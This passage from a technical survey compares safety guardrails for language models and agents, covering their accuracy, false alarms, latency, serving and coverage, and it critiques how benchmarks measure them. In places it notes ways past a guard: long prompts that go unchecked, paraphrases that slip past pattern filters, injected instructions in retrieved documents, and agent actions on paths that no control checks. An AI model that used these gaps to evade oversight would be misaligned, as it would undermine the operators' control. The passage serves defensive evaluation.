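More reasoning did not steadily improve any guard by much. When AdaGuard reasoned about everything, its score rose by 0.4 points and its delay more than quadrupled. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard took almost eight times as long at high effort as at low effort and scored 8.5 points lower, with drops on all six test sets. Long reasoning may have led it to reverse correct initial judgments, or a limit on output length may have cut off some answers before the verdict. A competitor made these measurements, and gpt-oss-safeguard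 might do better with other prompts or limits. Even so, operators shouldn't assume that the highest setting is the safest.

The effect of reasoning on AdaGuard's F1 depended on the test set. Reasoning raised F1 from 87.3% to 91.7% on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and from 86.6% to 88.2% on the custom policies, but lowered it from 92.9% to 89.6% on SorryBench.

The developers also classed input-policy pairs as easy or hard by how well three other models' verdicts agreed. Reasoning made little difference to F1 on easy pairs, but added seven to nine points on hard pairs in the earlier versions of the guard. In a second guard, built on a weaker 4B model, reasoning raised F1 on hard pairs from 21.8% to 44.9%. If only about one pair in seven is hard, as in the training data, an eight-point gain on hard pairs adds little more than one point overall.

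Reasoning also makes some correct verdicts wrong. During training, the developers had the guard judge the same pair with and without reasoning. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the guard chose to reason, and reversed a correct one in about 17%. It therefore changed about 40% of the verdicts in these cases, for a net accuracy gain of about 6 percentage points.

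The training reward uses this comparison to teach the guard when to reason. The guard gains 1.5 points when reasoning corrects its verdict and loses 1.25 when reasoning makes a correct verdict wrong. If the verdict is right with or without reasoning, the guard gains 1 point on a hard pair and 0.8 on an easy one. The guard used reasoning for 32% of the custom policies when trained with this part of the reward, but soon reasoned about nearly every policy without it.

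The saving is smaller than that percentage suggests. When the guard chose whether to reason, it still generated 58% of the extra tokens that full reasoning would have added, and took 65% as long. It may reason more often on the public benchmarks than on the custom policies, or write longer rationales when it does.

### SafePred: forecasting what an action will lead to

The hard cases for an agent include actions that look harmless but cause damage later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that need the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

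SafePred uses a language model as a world model, which predicts how an action will change the environment. Before each action, the model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then checks both predictions against the operator's policies. If it finds a violation, it explains the problem, the agent revises its plan, and the new action goes through the same check. One prompt covers the predictions, the check and the advice.

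As a classifier, SafePred was only slightly more accurate than guards that don't forecast. On labelled steps from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, its accuracy was 90.6% and its false positive rate (FPR) was 4.5%. HarmonyGuard, which judges the current state, had an accuracy of 89.5% and an FPR of 5.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an accuracy of 89.4% and the lowest FPR, 2.5%.

Agents followed policies more often and completed more tasks when SafePred ran alongside them. On WASP, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies rose from 54.8% to 97.6%, and the share it completed rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, compliance rose from 87% to 99% and completion from 22% to 35%.

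Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute this success largely to foresight about delayed harm. Their own results support that only weakly. They report that the agent completed 35% of the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, but 35% is the figure for all 100 tasks. The agent completed 24 of the other 56, which leaves 11 of the 44, or 25%. The corrected counts are:

| Guardrail | Long-term risk (44): complied | Completed | Short-term risk (56): complied | Completed |
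|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 | 46 | 12 |
| General safety prompt | 44 | 1 | 51 | 15 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 | 52 | 21 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 | 55 | 24 |

On the long-term tasks, SafePred prevented three violations, and the agent completed one more task than it did unguarded. The gains were larger on short-term risks, where a forecast should matter least. The same substitution affects the test that removed parts of the system. Without the long-term forecast, the agent completed 10 of the 44 tasks instead of 11, although the drop appears to be 12 percentage points in the published figures. SafePred's advice to the agent may matter more than its forecasts. However, the agent completed far fewer long-term tasks with HarmonyGuard, which also gives advice.

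SafePred substantially increases token use and latency. The average OS-Harm task used about 248,000 tokens with SafePred, compared with 159,000 with HarmonyGuard and 133,000 with no guardrail. Average latency rose from 78.5 with no guardrail to 232.6 with SafePred, almost the same as HarmonyGuard's 234.8. The paper gives no unit for latency, but seconds per task seems the most likely.

Forecasting also needs a capable model. With the two strongest models, compliance was 98% to 99% and completion 35% to 38%. With weaker ones, compliance was 92% to 94% and completion 19% to 24%, about the same as without a guardrail. Chen, Liao and colleagues explain that weaker models often mistake reasonable exploration for a serious risk. An 8B model they trained on stronger models' forecasts reached 94% compliance and 23% completion, but its training examples came from OS-Harm, so the test doesn't show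 how it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

### DreamGuard: forecasting without a language model's prose

DreamGuard also forecasts, but it predicts a compact numerical state instead of writing a description. For each proposed action, its recurrent network estimates the state that would follow. It then uses that state to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the trajectory. In training, steps shortly before a harmful action also count as risky, and earlier steps get less weight.

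Lin and colleagues tested both systems on four benchmarks. Recall here is the share of unsafe trajectories in which the guard intervened.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard recall | FPR | Seconds per call | SafePred recall | FPR | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.027 | 37.0% | 44.4% | 7.7 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.034 | 33.5% | 5.1% | 8.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.023 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 7.3 |
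| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.016 | 14.7% | 30.8% | 19.4 |

DreamGuard caught roughly two to five times as many unsafe trajectories as SafePred, depending on the benchmark, and was hundreds of times faster. But SafePred raised far fewer false alarms on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. If 1% of trajectories were unsafe, SafePred's precision on Agent Security Bench would be about 24% and DreamGuard's about 5%. DreamGuard's F1 on Agent Security Bench is higher (82.1% against 54.5%) mainly because the benchmark contains so many attacks.

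SafePred did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. Lin and colleagues argue that a forecast made separately from the risk judgment can leave out evidence the judgment needs, and that a language model must reprocess a growing history at every step. SafePred's developers attribute its failures to vague policies and weak reasoning by the underlying model. Both explanations are plausible. The tests may also not suit SafePred, because they are based on tool calls and it was built for agents that work through a screen. They also don't measure how well it helps the agent find a safer action.

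DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, the dataset it was trained on, where harm builds up over several steps. It intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. The percentages imply only 27 unsafe trajectories, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from 82% to 99%. Most of the rival guards' results on this measure fit a set of 31 trajectories, so the comparison may not be exact.

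Prediction was less useful against immediate dangers. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG-1.5 and Llama Guard 4, which don't forecast, had F1 scores of 80.0% and 78.3%, compared with 74.9% for DreamGuard. Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard without its forecast on ASSE-Security, scoring the current state instead of the predicted one. Recall barely changed, from 77.2% to 76.1%, but the FPR rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, so the forecast helped mainly by preventing false alarms.

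## Serving a guard within a latency budget

GuardReasoner took 36 milliseconds per query in one paper and 792 in another, probably because the two teams ran it differently. An operator can first decide how long a check may take, then choose a model, prompt and serving system that fit that limit. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber did this for its customer-facing agents.

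Persona Guardrail checks each user message before the agent receives it, and each reply before the user sees it. The guard model decides whether the text fits the agent's purpose, which developers describe in lists of allowed and blocked intents. For example, a ride-booking assistant should turn down a request for medical advice, even though the request is harmless.

### A limit of 100 milliseconds

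Both checks delay the conversation, so Uber limits each one to a fixed share of the application's own response time. Uber doesn't publish the share, but the resulting target is a P90 latency under 100 milliseconds for each model call. An exchange needs two calls, so if their delays are independent, 19% of exchanges include at least one call slower than the P90.

Network and serving delays kept outside providers' models from reliably meeting this target, so Pal and colleagues compared open models that Uber could run itself.

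| Model | Ordinary requests approved | Out-of-scope requests approved | Attacks approved | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |

The chosen model wrongly blocked the fewest ordinary requests but approved the most attacks. Qwen3-VL-30B approved half as many attacks and blocked only one to three percentage points more of the ordinary requests, but it was too slow for the latency limit, which therefore reduced recall somewhat.

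Qwen3-30B-A3B is faster than the 8-billion-parameter model because, as a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The server still has to hold all 30 billion in memory (about 30 gigabytes at 8 bits each).

### Prefill, decoding and the cached policy

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel, computes intermediate results that later tokens will need, and produces the first output token. In decoding, it generates each remaining token with another pass through the model. A guard that answers with one token, "allow" or "block", needs only prefill. *MOCAP* (2026), which presents a serving system for such requests, calls this prefill-only inference. The delay then depends almost entirely on the length of the guard's input.

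Persona Guardrail's prompt contains the instructions and the agent's whole policy, which make up about 93% of the input tokens and are the same in every request for that agent. The model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the server computes the intermediate results for this fixed text once, stores them, and then processes only the new message. This is called prefix caching, and it works only if the fixed text comes first and doesn't change. Each agent has its own policy, so a router sends each request to a machine that has already cached that agent's policy.

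Prefix caching weakens the latency argument for rule retrieval. ShieldAgent shortens its prompts by selecting rules for each action, but the selected rules vary, so the server can reuse less of its earlier computation. If a policy fits comfortably in the prompt, sending all of it every time may be faster than selecting rules from it. Retrieval can still improve accuracy, since models overlook violations when they read a long policy. Operators can also edit a cached policy freely, because only the first check after a change has to process it again.

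Uber also separated the routing software, which runs on CPUs, from the model, which runs on GPUs. This cut latency by about 30% compared with its previous, general-purpose serving system.

### What load does to the slowest checks

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so some find the processor busy and have to wait. Suppose every check takes the same time s, requests arrive at random and the processor handles one at a time. If it is busy for a share u of the time, then

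average wait = s × u / (2(1 − u))

If each check takes 20 milliseconds, the average wait before it starts is 10 milliseconds at 50% load, 40 at 80% and 190 at 95%. Real servers process several requests together, which changes these numbers, but the wait still rises steeply near full load.

Pal and colleagues measured Persona Guardrail on a single accelerator at between 5 and 50 queries a second. The median latency was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the P90 was 57 to 61. The P99 rose from 77 milliseconds at the lowest load to 104 at the highest, and passed 100 at 30 queries a second. Queueing probably explains most of the rise in the P99 but not the high P90, because even at 5 queries a second, when the accelerator was idle most of the time, one check in ten took about three times the median or longer. Those checks may have involved longer messages or a policy that wasn't in the cache. The accelerator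 was never more than 65% busy, so Uber is paying for spare capacity to limit the latency of the slowest checks.

An average would hide these slow checks. If 90 checks take 20 milliseconds and ten take 200, the mean is 38 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond limit, but one user in ten waits twice as long as the limit allows.

Uber also keeps delays short by rejecting any prompt over 4,096 tokens before the model reads it, which affected 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 production prompts. Pal and colleagues report that Persona Guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate production traffic. The true figure must be higher if rejected prompts count as blocked and most long prompts are legitimate. If rejected prompts instead go through unchecked, an attacker can bypass the guard with a long message.

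The load test leaves out network and application delays. Its median is also only about a quarter of the 95 milliseconds that the same model took in the earlier comparison of candidates. The new serving system's 30% saving is too small to explain this difference. Prefix caching might explain it if the earlier comparison ran without caching, but Pal and colleagues don't give a reason.

A one-token answer also makes scheduling easier, because the server can predict how long each request will take. *PrefillOnly* (2025) presents a serving engine that uses these predictions to run the shortest jobs first. The engine handles up to four times as many queries a second without raising the mean or P99 latency. Part of the gain comes from storing intermediate results for only one layer at a time, but caching a policy requires storing them for every layer.

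### How accurate the fast guard is

To measure accuracy, Pal and colleagues built PAGE, a benchmark of messages to and from four imaginary agents for office work, Slack, banking and travel. The main results cover 2,000 messages, about half of which the guard should block. The same model judged the messages with five versions of the policy.

| Policy in the prompt | Accuracy | Recall | FPR | Out-of-scope messages caught |
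|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 75.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Allowed intents | 93.2% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Allowed intents, revised | 95.9% | 95.3% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Blocked intents | 71.2% | 51.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Allowed and blocked intents | 94.9% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

Listing the allowed intents raised recall by 15 points without raising the FPR, and with prefix caching it adds little latency. Pal and colleagues revised the list after studying the guard's errors on this benchmark, which could have inflated the result. But accuracy was 96.0% on messages they had not used in the revision.

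The headline accuracy of 95.9% comes from allowed intents alone, but Uber's production policies also contain blocked intents. The last row may therefore be a better guide to the deployed system, and its FPR is more than twice as high. Uber's production figures are better than either row, with a false-allow rate below 2% and a false-block rate below 1%, but Uber doesn't publish how many labelled cases they are based on.

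Persona Guardrail judges each message separately and doesn't check the agent's tool calls. If a retrieved document contains an attacker's instructions, the agent may act on them before the guard checks the agent's reply. The reply check also adds a delay that the 100-millisecond limit doesn't include. Most chatbots show text as they write it, but here the user sees nothing until the agent has finished the whole reply.

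### PGuard: reading the protected model's own state

Alibaba's PGuard can check a reply as the protected model writes it, without a second language model. It reads the protected model's internal state at three layers, weights the layers for each token, and passes the result to small classifiers that score 29 categories of risk. One version scores each token's state separately. Two others also keep a running summary of earlier tokens, which generally makes them better at detecting harmful replies.

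Alibaba reports the delay as a percentage of the unguarded model's time. With eight concurrent requests, the time to the first token rose by at most 3.6% and the time for each later token by at most 3.1%. In a separate test at full load, PGuard raised the cost of text requests to 1.036 times that of the unguarded model.

The classifiers need little computation, but they can still slow the model down if it has to stop and wait for them. One version with a running summary reduced the server's output in tokens per second by 4.6% to 5.3% before optimization and by 1.5% to 2.0% afterwards. Part of the improvement came from updating the summary at every token but calculating risk scores only at every tenth token.

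Latency increases given as percentages are hard to compare with those given in milliseconds. If the protected model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 3.1% increase adds about 0.3 seconds to a 500-token reply, which is longer than two of Uber's checks usually take. But the user can read the reply as it appears, and is unlikely to notice 0.3 seconds spread over ten seconds.

Like other probes, PGuard needs access to the protected model's activations and must be retrained for each model, even one from the same family. Operators can change the threshold for each category at run time but, unlike Uber, can't add a new rule in plain language. PGuard gives its verdict only after the protected model has processed the prompt, so blocking the prompt doesn't save that computation.

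### Judging a reply before it is finished

Developers of a guard that checks a reply as it is generated have to choose how much text the guard reads before giving a verdict. An early verdict can stop a harmful reply sooner, but it relies on less evidence.

Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models, comes in two main versions. The generative version reads a complete text and writes a verdict, while the streaming version has extra classifiers that give a verdict at each token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 8-billion-parameter generative version an average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts. This average uses whichever treatment of "controversial" items scored better on each benchmark. Using either treatment throughout lowers the average to about 86%, slightly below a rival guard's 87.0%.

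In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the streaming version detects harmful replies. The last column is the share of safe replies that this version flagged at any point.

| Benchmark | Caught within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 4 | Within 6 | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.6% | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 76.5% | 92.0% | 96.3% | 97.7% | 15.3% |
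| XSTest | 74.4% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 33.8% | 52.8% | 64.1% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 25.7% | 36.9% | 76.2% | 90.9% | 12.6% |
| Average | 55.0% | 69.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 9.3% |

On average, the guard caught 55% of harmful replies within one sentence and 88% within six. The benefit of waiting varies greatly between benchmarks. On StreamSafe, the guard caught only about a quarter of harmful cases in the first sentence. StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning, where harm often develops gradually.

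Yu and colleagues also ran the generative version of Qwen3Guard after each sentence, on the text so far. It caught 70% of harmful replies within one sentence, as many as the streaming version caught within two, but it flagged 18.5% of safe replies, about twice as many as the streaming version. Their own guard, SentGuard, caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. They built the benchmark, StreamSafe, and trained SentGuard on data prepared in the same way, which gives SentGuard an advantage there. But SentGuard also did much better than both Qwen3Guard versions on WildGuardTest.

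Repeated checks also give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows the usual rule that a reply counts as unsafe if the guard flags it at any time, so false alarms add up over a long reply as they do over an agent's session. One remedy is to flag a reply only if its score stays high. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which trains a guard to forecast how harmful a reply will become, does this with a "debounced" trigger that ignores brief spikes. Such a rule may miss fewer harmful replies when used with PGuard's running averages. In over 95% of the cases flagged by the versions of PGuard that use them, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 20 tokens in a row.

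Of the harmful replies PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the reply. This figure leaves out the replies it missed, and some early flags may be reactions to the prompt, since the protected model's internal state reflects the prompt as well as the reply. On OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals, PGuard wrongly flagged 6.5% to 12.3% of replies, while Qwen3Guard's streaming version flagged 0.13%. Reacting to the prompt could explain PGuard's higher rate, but so could differences in training and thresholds.

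SentGuard holds each sentence until it has passed the check, so that users don't see unchecked text. The protected model writes the next sentence during the check. The user waits for the first sentence and its check, but sees no further delay as long as each check takes less time than writing a sentence.

Filtering for fixed text patterns doesn't require this trade-off. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter that holds back the piece of text that would complete a forbidden pattern. It makes exactly the same decisions as a filter that checks the whole reply at the end. But this guarantee covers only the listed patterns, so a paraphrase gets through.

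### COGNIT-Guard: a small model on a local chip

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a guard that generates no text, not even a one-token answer. The 322-million-parameter model reads the prompt once and returns the probability of a violation. It runs separately from the protected model, so it can also guard a model accessed through an API. The test data are mostly Chinese legal and compliance questions, where harmless queries often contain alarming words. For example, one query is whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime.

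The model takes 21.77 milliseconds on average to process one request on an idle Huawei Ascend 910C, a data-centre accelerator. Its weights need only about 0.65 gigabytes, so it would fit on a much smaller chip, but would probably run more slowly there. At 41 requests a second, about 90% of what the 910C can handle one at a time, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 98 milliseconds before the check starts.

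In the complete system, a classifier on an ordinary processor checks each prompt first and sends only uncertain cases to the accelerator. Chen tested it on 130 prompts. The first classifier settled 123 of them in an average of 38.9 milliseconds, and the other seven averaged 89.5 milliseconds. Across all 130, the mean latency was 41.6 milliseconds and the P95 was 76.3 milliseconds. Chen's method for setting the threshold limits only the mean, so the system can meet a 50-millisecond target even when uncertain prompts take about 90 milliseconds.

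Passing the request to the accelerator took 28.8 milliseconds, which was much of the delay on those seven prompts. Sending every prompt directly to the accelerator would take about 51 milliseconds per prompt. The first classifier therefore saves only about 9 milliseconds on average and makes the uncertain cases 39 milliseconds slower. Its main benefit is that the accelerator handles far fewer requests.

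The small model's reported FPR is 0.42%, compared with 35.7% before it was trained on such questions. The lower figure comes from one false alarm among 238 harmless prompts, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.07% to 2.34%. Recall was 98.4%. If 1% of prompts were violations, precision would be about 70%, with a range of 30% to 93% across the FPR interval.

The model did much worse on SafetyBench-ZH, a general Chinese safety test whose multiple-choice questions Chen converted into safe and unsafe items. Even after extra training on 458 general examples, it flagged 19.8% of the safe items. Its accuracy was 65.0%, while a guard that called everything safe would have scored 67.0%. Its recall, calculated from the published counts, was only 34%. Some of the drop may come from the conversion, since exam questions differ from what people type into a chatbot. Still, an operator with other kinds of traffic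 can't assume an FPR near 0.42%.

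## Comparing guardrails fairly across benchmarks

COGNIT-Guard flagged 0.42% of the safe items in one test set and 19.8% in another. Because a guardrail's false positive rate can vary this much with the data, readers can't rank two guardrails by comparing figures from different papers. Running every guardrail on the same tasks, around the same agent, removes much of this problem. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) did this for embodied agents, which control a body such as a household robot.

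### Six guardrails in one simulated household

The agent works in AI2-THOR, a 3D household simulator, and a language model plans its actions. Wang and colleagues gave it 300 safe tasks and 300 harmful instructions, such as starting a fire. They disguised the harmful instructions using five methods. Three use templates, such as claiming that the scene is fictional, and two search automatically for wording that works.

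The comparison covers six guardrails for this agent. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are guard models that can check either the instruction or the finished plan, with or without the robot's camera image. MADRA has several language-model agents debate the instruction. AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules just before the robot carries it out. RoboGuard and RoboSafe also use rules, but a language model fits them to the scene or the action, and both guardrails can request a new plan after a violation.

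The table covers the text-only versions, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. The last column instead comes from safe tasks with GPT-4o as the planner, and it excludes planner and simulator time.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks intercepted | Harm still done | Safe tasks blocked | Guard-only seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.9% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | instruction | 59.7% | 17.7% | 2.7% | 0.12–0.60 |
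| | plan | 51.7% | 20.2% | 18.4% | 0.12–0.60 |
| EMBGuard | instruction | 67.9% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 0.12–0.60 |
| | plan | 59.7% | 18.2% | 26.8% | 0.12–0.60 |
| MADRA | instruction | 52.1% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.72 |
| RoboGuard | plan | 7.3% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.59 |
| AgentSpec | action | 20.1% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 0.00 |
| RoboSafe | action | 77.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.81 |

RoboSafe intercepted the most attacks, but it also blocked three quarters of the safe tasks. The agent completed only 20.7% of the safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 61.9% without a guardrail. Llama Guard's check of the instruction allowed only slightly more harm than RoboSafe, and the agent still completed 59.2% of the safe tasks with Llama Guard.

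Even under one protocol, the interception rates aren't quite comparable. The unguarded agent did harm in only 42% of the attack episodes. In the rest, a guardrail that checks plans or actions may have had nothing dangerous to stop, while one that checks instructions still gets credit for blocking them. RoboGuard's interception rate was 7.3%, yet the share of attacks that ended in harm fell by 18 percentage points. A guardrail can't prevent harm in episodes where it does nothing, so Wang and colleagues probably counted an episode as a miss if RoboGuard rejected the first plan and accepted a later one. The share of attacks that ended in harm is therefore the fairer measure.

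### How a guard can seem to make the agent faster

Wang and colleagues also divide the average duration of guarded episodes by that of unguarded ones on the safe tasks. The ratio was 0.91 when Llama Guard checked the DeepSeek planner's plans, which, taken literally, would mean that the extra check shortened episodes by 9%.

A guard can shorten an episode by ending it early, but it can't speed up the planner or the robot. Wang and colleagues include blocked episodes in the average and explain that these stop early. This guard wrongly blocked 18.4% of the safe tasks, and each block saved the time the robot would have spent on the plan. If the guard took no time to run, the blocked episodes would have to be 49% shorter than usual to produce a ratio of 0.91. That is plausible, because the attack episodes it blocked with the GPT-4o planner lasted between 30% and 88% as long as the same episodes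 without it.

Random variation in the planner's response time may also have contributed. Another of the eight Llama Guard and EMBGuard set-ups had a ratio of 2.22, although none of them took more than 0.6 seconds per episode in the GPT-4o tests. A delay that small would produce that ratio only if an unguarded episode lasted about half a second.

A guard that refused every instruction at once would get a ratio close to zero, the best possible score. End-to-end time therefore rewards false alarms unless the FPR is reported alongside it. Guard-only time avoids this problem but leaves out delays that the guard causes elsewhere. For example, RoboGuard's 7.59 seconds don't include the time the planner needs to write a new plan after each rejection. Attack episodes that RoboGuard intercepted lasted up to 3.81 times as long as they would have without a guardrail.

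Ratios also depend on the speed of the protected agent. RoboSafe's ratio was 4.45 with the GPT-4o planner and 20.40 with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek runs have no guard-only times, so readers can't tell whether the guard was slower or the agent was faster. An operator needs both the guard's time and the agent's time. The most useful end-to-end figure would cover only safe tasks that the agent completed both with and without the guard.

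The benchmark's leaderboard combines these measurements by taking the mean of five scores. With both planners, Llama Guard's check of the instruction ranks first and RoboSafe ranks last. That ranking agrees with the table, but the method isn't sound in general. It gives a point of FPR the same weight as a point of recall, although at a prevalence of 1% there are 99 safe items for every unsafe one. It also scales latency between the fastest and slowest guardrails, so a speed score depends on which guardrails are included. With the GPT-4o planner, RoboGuard scores about 0.48 out of 1 for speed, but it would score 0 if RoboSafe, which is slower, were not included.

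### One detector at two thresholds

Adding the camera image lowered the recall of both guard models, whether they checked the instruction or the plan. Wang and colleagues conclude that images weaken the defence, but the image also lowered the FPR. When Llama Guard checked plans from GPT-4o, its recall fell from 55.6% to 33.9% and its FPR from 21.7% to 11.7%, so the ratio of recall to FPR rose slightly, from 2.6 to 2.9. EMBGuard's ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.7. The image may have made Llama Guard less likely to flag any plan, without making it worse at telling attacks from safe plans. Testing this would require comparing recall with and without the image at the same FPR.

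Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, set out to make such comparisons for Gate, their own company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. They tested it on 16 public datasets with 12,111 items in total and applied the same threshold to every dataset, because choosing the best threshold for each would inflate the results. They report two such thresholds, one that gives the highest F1 with an FPR of at most 1% and one that gives the highest F1 with no limit on FPR.

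| Threshold | Averaging | F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR at most 1% | all items pooled | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| | mean of datasets | 95.7% | 92.7% | 0.9% |
| Highest F1 | all items pooled | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% |
| | mean of datasets | 98.4% | 98.3% | 4.4% |

The second threshold has the higher F1, but about 73% of the test items are attacks. If only 1% were attacks, its precision would be about 19% and its F1 about 32%, compared with 49% and 65% for the first threshold. A developer who maximises F1 on a test set of mostly attacks will choose a threshold that raises too many false alarms in ordinary use. Goehausen and Sousa rightly use the stricter threshold for their main results.

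Pooling gives larger datasets more weight, while the mean of datasets counts a set of 125 items as much as one of 1,000. At the stricter threshold, Gate's recall is almost three points lower as a mean of datasets than when pooled, so it must do worse on some of the smaller datasets, though neither average shows which ones. The 1% limit applies only to the pooled items, and Gate's FPR was 2.7% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that tests for excessive blocking.

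In the embodied-agent benchmark, the method of averaging recall considerably affects the comparison between EMBGuard and Llama Guard. With the DeepSeek planner, Wang and colleagues give the five attacks equal weight, although every published percentage for one of them, RoboPAIR, fits a set of 134 episodes, not 300. Their average puts the recall of EMBGuard's instruction check 8 points above Llama Guard's. Pooling the episodes would increase the difference to almost 15 points, because it would give less weight to RoboPAIR, the attack on which EMBGuard did worst.

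### Matching the false positive rate

When a rival detector has a published FPR on a dataset, Goehausen and Sousa adjust Gate's threshold to match it and then compare the other scores. This is the fairest way to compare two detectors with different thresholds. On ILION-Bench, a dataset of 400 items, Gate's F1 ranges from 74.6% to 84.5% depending on the threshold. Lakera Guard, a competing product, has an F1 of 80.9%, so the choice of threshold determines whether Gate scores higher or lower.

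In practice the method often fails because the FPR is the metric that other developers publish least often. Only two of the seven comparisons with Lakera use an FPR measured for Lakera on the same dataset. Three others assume an FPR of 1%, including the one with the largest lead, 30 points. The remaining two use datasets that contain only harmless items, so the FPR is the only result and matching it leaves nothing to compare.

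The selection rules also favour Gate. For rivals other than Lakera, the report's main results table includes a matched comparison only if matching improves Gate's score. A note under the table discloses this. Goehausen and Sousa also choose each matched threshold on the same items they then score, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the result.

Gate has a larger advantage from its training data. The tested copies were trained on four fifths of the items in these datasets and scored on the rest. Most of the rival scores come from outside tests of finished products, which may never have been trained on these datasets. Goehausen and Sousa also ran tests that left a whole dataset out of training, and those results would be a better basis for the ranking.

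Some of the confidence intervals are too narrow. For ILION-Bench, Goehausen and Sousa drew samples of 380 items, to match the size of the rivals' tests, and got an interval of 83.7% to 85.4% for Gate's F1. But each sample presumably contains 380 of the same 400 items, so the samples hardly differ from one another. An interval seven or eight points wide would be more realistic for an F1 in this range measured on 400 items, and it would put Gate's lead over Lakera within the margin of error.

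### A missing latency, filled in from the competition

One of the report's charts plots each product's F1 against its FPR and shows latency by marker size. Gate's marker is sized to the median latency of its competitors. Goehausen and Sousa explain in the caption that Gate has no single representative latency because it is a cascade. That is a good reason to leave the marker out or to draw two. A reader who doesn't study the caption will mistake the competitors' figure for a measurement of Gate.

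Gate's actual latency distribution appears later in the report. About 90% of requests need only the first stage. The P50 is 53 milliseconds and the P90 is 60, but the P95 is 571 and the P99 is 612. The mean is 104 milliseconds, though few requests take about that long. If slightly more than 10% of requests needed the second stage, the P90 would jump to over 500 milliseconds.

Goehausen and Sousa describe Gate's mean latency of 104 milliseconds as the lowest among the published products, followed by Lakera's at 140. But if 20% of requests needed the second stage, Gate's mean would rise to about 160 milliseconds, above Lakera's. The competitors' times come from other papers and different hardware, and Gate's times exclude cold starts and sudden bursts of requests.

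### Coverage: the share of actions that a guardrail checks at all

Recall and FPR describe the items that reach the guardrail. An agent's actions can take other routes. A guardrail on the network connection to a tool server, for example, has no contact with a file that the agent's own software writes directly. The share of actions that a guardrail checks is its coverage. If nothing else stops the unchecked actions, then

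recall over all unsafe actions = share of unsafe actions checked × recall on those actions

A guardrail with a recall of 90% that receives half of the unsafe actions stops 45% of them.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) presents a tool that measures coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call over the network, a new program, or a background process that outlives the command that started it. It then identifies which paths a control can check from each of eight placements, one of which is having no control at all. A gateway in front of the network tool servers checks one path, and the permission system of the agent's own software checks five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could in principle check at least 13. Five paths cannot be checked from any placement outside the kernel.

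To test this, Toyoda and colleagues had an agent carry out 15 fixed actions while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They compared the sensor's record with the control's log and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented (blocked by something other than the policy, such as a firewall). The sensor matters because a control's log can't list actions that the control never received.

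The agent's permission system and a gateway, running together, checked seven of the 15 actions, all of them tool calls. The other eight, which included writing files and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, also checked seven actions, though its position would allow it to check far more. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message. Because the two arrangements checked different actions, together they would have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers for this reason, though they didn't test this combination.

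Seven out of 15 does not predict results on real traffic, because nobody knows how often agents take each path. The 15 actions also use only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other paths rest on analysis alone. A checked action may still get a wrong verdict. The kernel control detects that a program opened a file but not which tool call led to it, so it may have high coverage but inaccurate verdicts. Reports need to give coverage, recall and FPR together, because none of the three can replace the others.

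### A certified limit on missed attacks

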